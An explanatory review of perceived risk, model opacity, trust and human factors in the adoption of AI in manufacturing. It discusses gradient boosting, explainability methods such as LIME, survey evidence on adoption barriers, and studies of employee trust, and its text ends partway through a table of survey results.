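# Perceived risk and human factors in adopting AI on the factory shop floor

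## Accurate models that are hard to explain, and what perceived risk means

Manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which machines will break down, find defective parts, forecast demand and choose process settings such as temperature and speed. Most of these systems are statistical models that learn from a plant's past records. Their usefulness depends on the people who work on the shop floor, the part of a factory where goods are made. An operator, technician, inspector or process engineer usually has to act on the output, and can instead ignore it, override it or oppose the whole system.

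A 2019 European study identified three obstacles to smart manufacturing, in which connected machines, sensors and software share data and partly run themselves. The obstacles were the perceived risk of new technology, the complexity of connecting it to existing machines, data and work routines, and human factors (the abilities, workload, trust and working conditions that determine how people and a system perform together). Later authors linked perceived risk to AI models, which are often too complex for anyone to explain.

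### What the models do in a factory

*2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes quality control, maintenance and scheduling as tasks that used to rely on manual work and that algorithms can now handle. Plants have traditionally serviced machines at fixed intervals. A model can detect early wear from vibration and temperature readings and alert a technician, who decides whether to stop the machine. In inspection, a camera photographs each part, a model labels it good or defective, and an inspector checks some or all of the labels. Process engineers receive suggested settings, and planners receive demand forecasts.

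According to the same roadmap, industrial data are still noisy and incomplete, a model trained on one machine or plant often does poorly on another, and integration remains hard. The roadmap also lists opacity as a barrier because engineers struggle to trust outputs they cannot understand.

### How gradient boosting reaches a prediction

Apart from images and sound, much factory data sits in tables, with one row per part or per hour and one column per sensor or setting. Gradient boosting, a standard method for such tables, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ("is the spindle above 80 degrees?") that leads to an end point, called a leaf, which holds a number.

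Suppose a plant wants to predict how many hours a cutting tool will last, and one tool in its records lasted 40 hours (the figures are invented). The first tree puts this tool in a leaf with a value of 30, which leaves an error of 10. The software then builds a second tree to predict the leftover errors. In that tree, the tool shares a leaf with three others, and their four leftover errors are 10, 8, 6 and 3. The leaf's value is the sum of these errors divided by their count plus a small constant, here 0.5, so it is 27 / 4.5 = 6. The constant keeps leaves with few rows from making overly large corrections. The prediction for the tool is now 36. A third tree works on the remaining 4 hours, and so on for hundreds of rounds. To predict the life of a new tool, the software runs its readings through every tree and adds up the values.

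Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper that introduced one of the most widely used programs for the method, write the result as a plain sum:

ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is the row of readings, K is the number of trees, and each f is one tree's leaf number. To choose a question, the program sorts each sensor's values, tries the possible cut points and keeps the one that reduces the error most after subtracting a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. Users usually scale down each new tree's contribution to leave later trees something to improve.

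Each step is simple, but there are too many steps for a person to follow. By default, an XGBoost tree applies up to six yes-or-no tests in a row, which gives at most 2⁶ = 64 leaves. A model with 500 such trees holds up to 32,000 leaf values, and one prediction adds up 500 of them after as many as 3,000 tests. An engineer could print every tree, but the spindle temperature may appear in several hundred of them, with a different threshold each time and after different earlier tests. If the temperature rises by two degrees, some trees move the prediction up and others move it down, and the practical way to learn the net effect is to run the model again. A model whose output users can see but whose reasons they cannot follow is called an opaque model, or black box.

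A single decision tree with three levels of questions has at most eight leaves and fits on a card taped to the machine. A technician can check each question against the gauges and can object, for example, that an 80-degree threshold dates from before the plant changed its coolant. The drawback is lower accuracy. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* notes that a single tree is usually not strong enough for practical use.

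Deep neural networks are even more opaque. They pass the input through many layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the final output matches the known answers. Factories use these networks mainly for images and signals. One public set of inspection data holds 7,348 greyscale photographs of pump castings, each 300 by 300 pixels, so a network starts from 90,000 brightness values per photograph. A technician can understand a decision tree's split on temperature, but nobody can interpret a weight on a single pixel.

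Developers often respond with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. An explanation may be a heatmap that colours the parts of a photograph that most influenced the output, or a set of Shapley values, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction. Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, applied several such methods to models for casting photographs, metal surface defects and machine sounds, and found that the explanations matched physically meaningful defects and faults. They did not test whether the explanations made operators trust a model more, which they considered outside the scope of their work.

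In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining opaque models afterwards, because the explanation comes from a second calculation that may not match what the model did. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends that developers build models people can read in the first place. Researchers disagree about whether readable models predict about as well as opaque ones, so this approach may reduce accuracy.

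### Does accuracy cost readability?

Boosted trees became established by winning prediction competitions. Chen and Guestrin found that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published by the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost, a boosted-tree system. A flexible model can pick up combinations that a simple one misses, such as a temperature that harms the product only at high humidity and only on one of the machines.

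In more recent tests, several opaque methods perform similarly. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, compared three families of models on 1,815 datasets, all with default settings. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of them, neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, on 34.5%. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report that newer pretrained models now rank above boosted trees on the TabArena leaderboard. But *Beyond IID* (2026), a test on 142 datasets, reports that pretrained models match or beat the older methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while boosted trees and ordinary neural networks stay ahead on larger tables and on "grouped" data, where the model must make predictions for sources it was not trained on. This happens in a factory whenever a model is trained on nine machines and installed on a tenth.

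All of these models are opaque. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that more accurate models are generally harder to interpret. Rule sets, single decision trees and linear models are easy to read but only modestly accurate, while deep networks are more accurate but hard to read.

The best evidence that accurate models need not be hard to explain comes from generalised additive models, which compute a prediction as a sum of one curve per variable. An engineer can look at the temperature curve and see everything that temperature contributes. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven such models with seven common alternatives in 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025),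 in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found neither type consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets with more variables, but their advantage shrank over the years. An earlier comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, summarised in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), did find opaque models more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from choosing a readable one was limited.

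Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built an additive model that ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods across 300 datasets. They also compared it with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, on 40 datasets, using test cases from regions left out of the training data, and the additive model lost less accuracy. This matters in a plant because materials and settings drift. However, the model includes a surface for every pair of variables as well as a curve for each one, and the version without pairs did less well in their trials. With 50 sensors, that makes 50 curves and up to 1,225 surfaces. Each is readable alone, but a process engineer could fairly call the collection opaque too, unless training pushes most of the surfaces close to zero.

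The survey and the rebuttals disagree partly because they compare different models on different tasks. The survey's account fits comparisons of single decision trees and linear models with deep networks on complex tasks, while the rebuttals concern newer additive models on tabular data. A factory working with a table of sensor readings therefore probably gives up little accuracy by choosing a readable model, so opacity is partly a choice. These comparisons leave out photographs and sound, for which deep networks remain the natural choice, and using them means accepting their opacity.

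### Perceived risk and its kinds

Perceived risk is the loss a person expects from using a technology. It may be higher or lower than the loss the technology actually causes. A model that misses one defect in 200 can worry an inspector who misses one in 50, particularly if the model's misses look absurd to a person. A crew that has seen no failures for a year may expect too little loss.

On a shop floor the expected losses fall on different people:

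| Expected loss | Example | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad parts | The model passes a cracked casting or scraps good ones | Quality staff, customers |
| Injury | A machine restarts while a hand is inside the guard | Operators, technicians |
| Blame | Someone follows a wrong alert, or overrides a right one, and has to answer for it | Whoever made the call |
| Lost skill | Judgement fades once the model makes the daily decisions | Inspectors, technicians |
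| Surveillance | Sensors on the machine also record its operator's pace | Operators |
| Lost job | The plant needs fewer inspectors | Workers whose task the model covers |
| Wasted investment | The system never works with the old machines, or nobody uses it | Owners, plant managers |

Some of these worries have a basis in research, and others are still in dispute. Ahangar and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on AI can wear down practical skills, so that workers cope in familiar situations but struggle in new ones. In an earlier survey, *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan (2025) describe an open debate about whether AI in factories strengthens workers or takes away their skills and jobs.

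The table also suggests that opacity drives only some of the perceived risk. A good explanation could plausibly ease the fear of bad parts, and also the fear of blame, since the inspector could cite it afterwards. But an explanation such as a heatmap seems unlikely to reassure anyone about redundancy or surveillance.

### Trust, reliance and the two steps of adoption

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. *Trust Us* sets out a simple model of trust in AI in which a person weighs this attitude against the perceived risk and then forms an intention to rely on the system or not. An inspector may therefore trust a model but still decline to use it for brake parts because the risk seems too high.

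Reliance is what the person then does, and other factors also affect it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions saving time and reducing workload among them. An inspector with four seconds per part may accept outputs from a model they distrust. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk all influence whether operators use automation, and that large individual differences make their use of it hard to predict.

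*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. For example, an inspector might check castings with a model's help. If the model correctly labels a casting defective because of a hairline crack, but the inspector sees nothing and passes it, that is under-reliance. If the model labels a good casting defective because of an oil stain and the inspector scraps it, that is over-reliance.

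In an invented example, the model labels 500 castings during a shift and gets 480 right. An inspector who accepts every label makes 20 wrong decisions, all from over-reliance. A more suspicious inspector overrides 50 labels, of which 10 were wrong and 40 were right. That inspector catches 10 of the model's errors but misses the other 10 and adds 40 new ones, for a total of 50. If the 50 overrides had covered all 20 wrong labels and 30 right ones, the total would have been 30. The inspector agrees with the model 90% of the time in both cases, so a plant that logs only the rate of agreement cannot tell them apart. Even the better case produces more errors than accepting every label. Because the model is already right 96% of the time, an inspector has to override very selectively to reduce errors.

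Opacity can affect how well an inspector tells a model's correct labels from its wrong ones. An inspector who can see that the model based a label on an oil stain has grounds to reject it. Without the reason, the inspector has only the part, the label and a general impression of how often the model is right. Whether explanations help in practice has to be tested by experiment, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong label could also make inspectors rely too much on the model.

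Adoption involves two decisions by different people. A firm decides to install a system, and its workers then decide whether to use it. Managers weigh the risks of wasted investment and bad parts, while workers on the line also worry about being blamed and losing their skills or jobs, so workers can see risk in a model that managers consider safe. Lee and See cite paper mills where, well before today's opaque models reached factories, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undercut the benefits of equipment the mills had already bought. Workers don't always have that choice. If a model's output drives a reject arm directly, an inspector cannot decline individual labels, and opposition has to take another form, such as switching the station to manual or complaining to the union. A survey that asks firms whether they have installed AI will miss how workers respond to it, and an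 experiment on how inspectors treat a model's labels reveals little about why another plant never bought one.

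## The European expert survey behind the three obstacles

The three obstacles to smart manufacturing come from a survey of people who develop and study the technology, reported in *Innovation landscape and challenges of smart technologies and systems* (Micheler, Goh and Lohse, 2019). The team ran the survey from Loughborough University in England for Co-FACTOR, an EU-funded project that brought together six European research projects to get their results into industry faster. Anecdotes from industry suggested that firms were struggling to introduce smart technology, but the team found few studies of practitioners' views on why.

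### Who answered, and what they chose

The team sent an online questionnaire to 130 people in a European database of experts, all members of smart technology projects. Sixty-three people from twelve countries replied, 34 of them academics and 29 from industry. About two thirds described their perspective as technical and a third as economic or strategic. More than half had over five years' experience.

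Such a group can answer well on interfaces, standards and data formats. It is less reliable on shop-floor conditions, because people who build prototypes meet the technical problems first and may have moved to another project by the time operators decide whether to use the result. The 29 industrial respondents could in principle include an operator, but Micheler and colleagues report no answers from operators as a group. Background affected the answers. On a five-point maturity scale, academics rated cloud storage almost a point higher than industrial experts did, while industrial experts rated self-diagnosing machines higher. Operators might well have ranked the obstacles differently.

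The questionnaire covered many technologies, including machine learning, sensor networks, camera inspection and machines that calibrate or repair themselves. Respondents placed each one on the hype cycle, a curve from the consultancy Gartner that shows interest in a new technology rising to a peak, dropping into a "trough of disillusionment" and recovering once people learn what the technology is good for. They saw machine learning as heading into the trough but still expected it to have a considerable effect on manufacturing.

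The question about barriers covered smart components and technologies as a whole, so the percentages don't measure obstacles to AI in particular, or to unexplainable models. Respondents could choose as many barriers as they liked. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages, assuming that all 63 people answered this question.

| Main barrier | Share of experts | Approximate number |
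|---|---|---|
| Ease of implementation | 54% | 34 |
| Too few industrial standards | 51% | 32 |
| Compatibility with existing machines | 46% | 29 |
| Poorly integrated communication technology | 43% | 27 |
| Insufficient know-how | 40% | 25 |
| Poorly integrated data processing | 37% | 23 |
| Too little flexibility | About 20% | 13 |

The exact order of the barriers means little, because only two more people named the first than the second, and only nine more named the first than know-how. The barriers also overlap, since missing standards and incompatible old machines are a large part of what makes a system hard to implement. The broader pattern is more reliable, with most of the common answers concerning connecting equipment. Micheler and colleagues concluded that integration barriers matter most. They also mention weak management priority, research funding and staffing as barriers. They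 don't discuss any questionnaire answers about distrust of a system's output or fear for jobs.

### The Brussels workshop

Trust came up at a workshop in Brussels on 13 October 2016, which the team held to check and extend the survey. Eight academics, five people from industry and four consultants attended. They first wrote down barriers, limitations and expected effects of smart technologies. They then saw one another's suggestions and could give one point to each of as many as they liked.

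The participants distinguished single components, such as a smart sensor, from whole systems. For components, the barriers were proving the return on investment, privacy, old equipment and access to data. For systems, they were technical trust, skills, ownership of data, semantics (whether different machines attach the same meaning to the same data) and awareness of the technology.

The study's closest reference to the worry about opaque models is "technical trust", which Micheler and colleagues do not define. It could mean an engineer's doubt that connected machines will keep running, a manager's doubt about a supplier or an inspector's doubt about an algorithm. Acceptance of change appears in a separate list of "limitations" for components, next to data quality, data availability and mismatched hardware. The participants, who were academics, consultants and industry experts, also expected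 smart technology to make workers more satisfied in the long term. They may be right, but they were predicting the effects on other people's jobs.

### How the lists became three obstacles

Micheler and colleagues reached their three headings by argument. They report no procedure for sorting the answers into categories and no vote on the categories, but their discussion makes their reasoning fairly clear.

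One obstacle, the perceived risk of novel technologies, begins with the decision to invest. A firm has to justify a new system before buying it, but the benefits appear only after successful integration, and some of them, such as the value of the data or happier workers, are hard to price. The experts also thought that none of the technologies had reached its full potential, so a firm had no established case to compare itself with. Another obstacle, the complexity of integration, combines the experts' answers on implementation, standards, old machines and data exchange.

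The third obstacle, human factors, has the least support. The discussion section calls it "human and organisational factors", which the abstract shortens. Know-how, skills, awareness, acceptance of change and management priority could all fall under this label, but the authors barely discuss it separately. Their three recommendations, none of which deals with operators, are better transfer of knowledge from universities to industry, a framework to help managers decide whether to buy new technology, and funding for work on harmonisation and integration.

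Perceived risk in this study therefore mainly means a firm's doubt that a novel system will pay off. The study cites earlier interviews in which companies had no clear idea of the benefits of Industry 4.0 and so saw more risk in investing. Suppose a plant is considering a €200,000 camera inspection system (the figures are invented). The system pays for itself in two years if it saves €100,000 a year, but in ten if it saves €20,000. Without results from a similar plant, the manager cannot tell which is more likely. A year of savings data from such a plant would narrow that range a lot, while a heatmap that explains each rejected part would do little.

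### How opaque models entered the argument

Two years later, researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana and the software company Qlector linked perceived risk to opaque models. *Towards Active Learning Based Smart Assistant for Manufacturing* (Zajec, Rožanec and colleagues, 2021) cites the European study for the three obstacles, which it calls risks. It adds that several of the most accurate algorithms, such as gradient boosting and deep neural networks, are hard to explain and justify, and so pose a significant perceived risk on the shop floor.

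The addition has no citation or data of its own, and it changes the meaning of the term. The 2019 study used the term for financial doubts, mostly a firm's, about any new technology. The 2021 sentence uses it for the shop floor's doubts about two families of models whose reasoning nobody can explain. Later readers could easily mistake the 2021 claim for a finding of the survey.

The hypothesis that opacity reduces trust in AI is reasonable. A shift leader who stops a line on a model's advice may have to defend the decision to a plant manager, and citing the model is a weak defence. Opacity could also add to the original financial doubt, if managers hesitate to pay for a system that its own engineers cannot explain. But for years authors mostly repeated the claim without testing it. The 2026 roadmap by Lee and colleagues still cites a literature review on explainable AI to support its statement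 about engineers' distrust, and does not measure how engineers react. Other groups have since measured the effect of opacity on trust, in an experiment and in a survey in China.

### The demand-forecasting assistant

Zajec and colleagues made the claim while presenting a software assistant meant to reduce the problem. The assistant forecasts daily demand for each combination of material and client at a European automotive manufacturer. They trained the forecasting model on three years of data in 516 series, covering 279 materials and 149 clients.

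The screen has four parts. The first lists the forecast demand from each client, and the user can correct any number. The second explains a chosen forecast by showing the three inputs that influenced it most. The third offers decisions, such as booking a new transport or adding the goods to an existing one with enough room, which the software selects with simple rules. In the fourth, the user records the reason for a decision by picking one from a list or writing their own. The software stores forecasts, explanations, options and choices in a knowledge graph, a database that records how items relate to one another, so that developers can trace each decision back to the forecast that led to it.

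The explanations come from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME explains one prediction at a time, using only the model's inputs and numerical outputs. It makes many altered copies of the row of inputs behind that prediction and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

Here is an invented case with only two inputs. The model forecasts 120 units for a Monday after a week of high orders, and LIME tries out the alternatives:

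| Row | Orders last week | Day | Model's forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | High | Monday | 120 | 1 |
| Orders altered | Typical | Monday | 78 | 0.5 |
| Day altered | High | Other | 108 | 0.5 |
| Both altered | Typical | Other | 72 | 0.25 |

High orders add 42 units on a Monday and 36 on another day. The Monday rows count twice as much, so the formula credits high orders with (2 × 42 + 36) / 3 = 40 units. By the same arithmetic, Monday gets (2 × 12 + 6) / 3 = 10. The best-fitting formula is:

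forecast ≈ 69.3 + 40 (if orders were high) + 10 (if it is Monday)

A planner would see that last week's orders mattered most and the day second. With dozens of inputs, the software works the same way, but it usually draws thousands of altered rows at random, so two runs can give slightly different answers.

For the original row, the formula gives 119.3, while the model gave 120. The formula is close here, but it is still an approximation that holds only near this row. Rudin raises this objection to explaining opaque models afterwards. The formula also does not show that high orders matter more on Mondays than on other days.

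The assistant lets users remove an input from the explanation if they think it does not account for the forecast. This feedback is useful but hard to interpret, because users may make the same click for different reasons. The user may have spotted a flaw in LIME's imitation of the model, or may have caught the model relying on something senseless. The input may also matter for a reason the user does not know.

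Unedited forecasts are even harder to interpret, and the software treats them as approved. A planner who checked the number and agreed leaves the same record as one who never looked at it, and a planner who distrusts the system and works from a private spreadsheet would seem to approve every forecast. From this record alone, a company could not tell acceptance from over-reliance or neglect.

The question did not arise in practice, because the company never put the assistant into production use. Zajec and colleagues say they therefore could not assess how users perceived the explanations, or what effect the explanations and suggested decisions had. They assessed the forecasts on data from industrial partners. They had also designed a module to pick the most informative questions to ask users, but had not yet built it. The work that introduced the claim about opaque models therefore shows that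 a team can connect forecasts, explanations and feedback in one program, but it provides no evidence on whether workers resist such models or whether explanations help. The task was also a planner's desk job, while the claim was about the shop floor.

### What later surveys rank first

Later surveys and reviews rank the obstacles differently. In *Exploring the factors driving AI adoption in production*, Heimberger, Horvat and Schultmann (2024) screened more than 3,800 publications and kept 47 that dealt with AI, production and adoption together. They identified 35 factors in these papers and counted how many papers raised each one.

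Most of the official figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which asks firms why they do not use AI. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* gives the 2024 results for manufacturers. Two sources give the 2025 results. Euronews (2026) reported on medium-sized firms in all sectors, and *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* covers firms that had at least considered AI. The latter comes from the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. IIoT World's *The 2026 Industrial AI Readiness Report* is a trade survey on AI in industry.

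| Source | Basis | Most common obstacles | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micheler and colleagues | 63 experts | Implementation 54%, standards 51% | Know-how 40% |
| Heimberger and colleagues | 47 publications, 2010–2024 | Skills (35 papers), data (25) | Compatibility (15), trust (15) |
| OECD | All EU manufacturers with ten or more staff, 2024 | Expertise 7.5%, data 5.0% | Legal worries 4.9%, incompatibility 4.8%, cost 3.9% |
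| Euronews | All EU firms with 50–249 staff, 2025 | Expertise 10.5% | Incompatibility 6.4%, cost 5.7% |
| AI Council at BCCI | EU firms that had considered AI, 2025 | Expertise 70.3%, legal uncertainty 53.6% | Not useful 17.8% |
| IIoT World | Trade survey, 2026 | Data quality 54%, old systems and data silos 48% | Trust, explainability and transparency 43% |

According to Eurostat, only 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more staff used AI in 2024, yet just 7.5% of all such manufacturers blamed a lack of expertise for not using it. This is probably because most non-users had never considered AI and so had no decision to explain. Among firms that had considered it, seven in ten cited expertise. Denmark is usually among the leaders in AI adoption, yet an unusually high share of its medium-sized firms report missing expertise (15.4%, according to Euronews). The reason may be that more Danish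 firms have got far enough with AI to notice what they lack.

Skills rank first among the obstacles in every Eurostat-based result and in the literature review, but the experts ranked know-how fifth. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this gap doesn't show that the ranking changed over time. The experts had the skills themselves and were judging technologies they were helping to develop.

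I think a better explanation is that the ranking depends on how far a firm has got in adopting AI. The Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of firms in several countries and sectors, in which those using little or no AI most often cited a lack of skills, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. Manufacturers that already use AI complain more about systems. Assembly Magazine reports that nearly a third of manufacturers named the integration of software platforms as a top challenge, in a survey where 56% had AI only in selected areas and 10% had it fully embedded in their operations. Data quality and old systems also top the IIoT World list. A firm cannot begin without an automation engineer, and once it has hired one, it discovers what its old machines will not connect to. The 2019 experts, who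 were already building systems, answered like firms at this later stage. Skills and integration are also hard to separate, because the right engineer makes integration easier. US census data are more informative than opinion surveys about how much integration costs a plant.

The financial meaning of perceived risk is well supported. In the review by Heimberger and colleagues, 20 papers discuss performance measures, including expected returns, and 19 discuss investment, compared with 15 for trust. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the OECD interviewed business associations and companies, which said that medium-sized manufacturers tend to adopt AI only after seeing concrete results from a trial. Cost ranks low in the Eurostat figures, which fits the 2019 account because a firm may be able to afford a system and still doubt that it will recover its cost.

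There is less evidence on opacity. The eight reasons that the OECD reports from Eurostat are expertise, data, legal consequences, compatibility, privacy, cost, ethics and lack of usefulness. None of them covers models that people cannot understand or workers who oppose them, so these statistics cannot show that opacity is a minor obstacle.

The IIoT World survey did include trust, and 43% of respondents chose the answer that combined it with explainability and transparency. This is the strongest support for the 2021 claim in these surveys, although some of those respondents may have been worried about suppliers or data. The respondents were also unusually keen on the technology. Of those surveyed, 64% were using or planning AI for predictive maintenance, while only about one in ten EU manufacturers used AI for any purpose in 2024. The count of 15 papers on trust in the literature review is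 weaker evidence than it looks. Heimberger and colleagues note that some factors in their list are based on empirical findings and others only on expectations, and their count does not separate the two.

The OECD interviews come closest to matching the 2021 claim. Companies said that some operators and managers struggle to accept a model's output when they cannot follow its logic. For example, if a system suggests slowing a machine to prevent defects, a supervisor may override it unless the reason is clearly explained. Managers also dismissed suggestions that contradicted their own experience. An explanation could plausibly help in these cases, at least when the model is right.

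The same interviewees also described resistance that had little to do with opacity. Employees who feared for their jobs cooperated less, and operators were less willing to share what they knew or to check data if they thought this could make them redundant. These accounts also come from companies and business associations, so their evidence about operators is second-hand, as it was in 2019.

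## Does opacity lower trust? An experiment and a survey in China

Authors still state as fact that factory workers distrust models they cannot follow. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) claims that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch off software the first time it gives them a false result they cannot explain, but offers no count of such cases. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of AI for industrial robots, reports that researchers repeatedly link adoption to interpretability and operator trust, especially where a failure could do serious harm. In a proper test, people would rate their trust in one of two versions of a system that differ only in whether they give reasons.

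### An imagined sales forecast

Yu, Li and Fan (2023), in *Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity*, ran such a test in China. They recruited 400 people with work experience through Credamo, an online survey platform, and kept 375 after discarding careless answers. The average participant was 31, and 76% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. About 30% worked in production or manufacturing and almost as many in IT and electronics. Probably few of them were line operators, given their education.

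Each participant read a short text about a sales executive at a beverage company who prepares weekly sales forecasts with an AI system. In the version that 191 people read, the system gives only its forecast. The other 184 read that it also gives information about how it reached the forecast. Participants then rated a series of statements from 1 to 7. The three statements measuring trust were that they would rely heavily on the system, trust it completely and feel comfortable relying on it.

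Yu and colleagues also measured two judgements from psychological research on stress. A challenge appraisal is a person's sense that a situation offers gains or growth, and a threat appraisal is the sense that it could do harm. A person can have both at once.

| Average rating (1–7) | Forecast only | Forecast with explanation | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
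| Trust | 3.97 | 5.48 | +1.51 | 1.19 |
| Challenge | 4.80 | 5.34 | +0.55 | 0.50 |
| Threat | 2.92 | 2.65 | −0.27 | 0.21 |

The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, compares each difference with how widely individual ratings vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, so the explanation had a large effect on trust and a small one on threat. Trust ratings varied about twice as much among people who saw only the forecast as among those who also saw the explanation, so some of the forecast-only group trusted it quite readily and others hardly at all.

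The experiment is good evidence that opacity can lower trust, at least on first contact. But it compared giving an explanation with giving no reasons at all, and participants only imagined the job. If they answered the questions in the order the paper lists them, they also rated how much the system revealed before they rated their trust, which may have hinted at the expected answer. A high trust score also isn't always desirable, because someone who would trust a forecasting system "completely" is likely to rely on it too much.

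### From opacity to threat to distrust

According to Yu and colleagues, employees who cannot see how an AI system makes decisions find its behaviour unpredictable. They then fear losing control at work, see the system as a threat and trust it less. Explanations are supposed to prevent this by showing employees how the system decides.

To check, the team used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. After adjusting for gender, age and education, the explanation lowered the threat rating by 0.284 points. Each extra point of threat went with 0.312 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that runs through threat:

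0.284 × 0.312 ≈ 0.089 points of trust

The same calculation for challenge gives 0.531 × 0.294 ≈ 0.156. The explanation raised trust by 1.528 points in total, so about 6% of the gain came through threat, about 10% through challenge, and the other 84% through neither. The 95% confidence interval for the threat part, 0.009 to 0.183, only just excludes zero.

The fear of losing control has the weakest support, though it is the most intuitive part of the explanation. The questionnaire had no item about it. The threat items covered whether working with AI seems like a threat, seems long and tiresome, might reveal one's weaknesses or might hurt one's self-esteem. Yu and colleagues had also expected people who saw only the forecast to feel more threat than challenge, but these people scored 2.9 on threat and 4.8 on challenge. Yu and colleagues suggest that employees have got used to opaque AI and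 consider it efficient.

The order of the last two steps, threat and trust, is also uncertain. The researchers assigned the explanation at random, but each person rated both in one sitting. People who trust a system for some other reason may feel less threatened as a result. A simpler account of the unexplained 84% is that people trust a forecast more when it comes with reasons because it looks better supported, whether or not they feel threatened.

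A sales forecast also poses little threat to a sales executive. An inspector who expects a camera system to take over the inspection station has more to lose, so threat could matter more on a shop floor than it did here. An explanation would do little to ease that threat.

### When explanations unsettle people

The effect of an explanation also depended on how much participants thought they knew about AI. The more expert they felt, the less the explanation raised their sense of challenge and the less it reduced their sense of threat. Applied to the raw seven-point scores, the published coefficients give these estimates:

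| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Effect of explanation on threat | Effect of explanation on challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.65 | +0.67 |
| 5 (about average) | −0.07 | +0.26 |
| 7 | +0.51 | −0.14 |

For people who rate their own expertise at the top of the scale, an explanation makes the system seem more threatening. It still raises their trust, because perceived threat accounts for little of its effect on trust. With the same coefficients, the increase is about 1.1 points for this group, compared with 1.7 points for those who rate themselves at 3.

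Yu and colleagues conclude that people with little knowledge overestimate transparent AI, but their data can't show that, since participants never worked with a system whose real quality had been measured. The knowledge scores are also doubtful, because participants rated themselves after reading the text, and the explanation itself may have made some of them feel more knowledgeable. Those who thought the system revealed more also rated their own knowledge higher (a correlation of 0.35).

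An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers suggests another way openness could backfire. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, Yu and Li (2022) traced the effect of transparency on trust along two parallel paths, one through how effective the AI seems and one through the discomfort it causes. An explanation can raise trust by making the system look competent, but lose some of that trust if it also makes people uneasy.

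Yu and colleagues also cite mixed results from research on other kinds of software. In one study, transparency did not increase trust in a program that recommends artworks. In another, on systems that give advice, more information helped up to a point, but further detail made users feel they understood less. A maintenance technician who gets a list of forty sensor readings with every alarm could well react the same way.

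Losing trust in a model is sometimes justified. If an explanation shows a process engineer that the model's advice rests mainly on a humidity sensor that has been faulty since spring, the engineer will trust the model less, and the plant will be better off. Experiments that count every rise in trust as a success do not account for this case.

### Engineers at a petrochemical company

In *An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) surveyed engineers at a large firm in eastern China that had just introduced an AI system to detect equipment faults. The system's deep-learning model monitors machinery such as rotating equipment and raises an alarm when it detects a possible failure. Engineers then check the machine and decide whether it needs maintenance.

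In April and May 2020, 206 engineers responded to the survey, and 180 questionnaires were usable. Most respondents were men with at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half were between 31 and 40. They were closer to the shop floor than the people in the experiment, but they were engineers, not operators.

Li and colleagues started from the idea that users cannot judge an opaque model directly and so look for cues in the organisation around them. They measured three:

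- **Management commitment:** whether the company supports AI projects, encourages the use of AI and recognises employees' efforts.
- **Authoritarian leadership:** whether the engineer's own leader demands complete obedience, makes every decision and punishes people who break the rules.
- **Trust in the AI promoters:** whether the people who introduce the system and train its users have enough expertise, put the company first and will not harm the engineer's personal interests.

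The survey had no questions about what co-workers thought of the system, so it can't show whether trust spreads among colleagues.

| Factor | Average rating (1–7) | Coefficient for trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI promoters | 5.65 | 0.53 |
| Management commitment | 5.54 | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian leadership | 4.50 | 0.13 |
| Confidence in using AI | 5.71 | −0.05 (not significant) |

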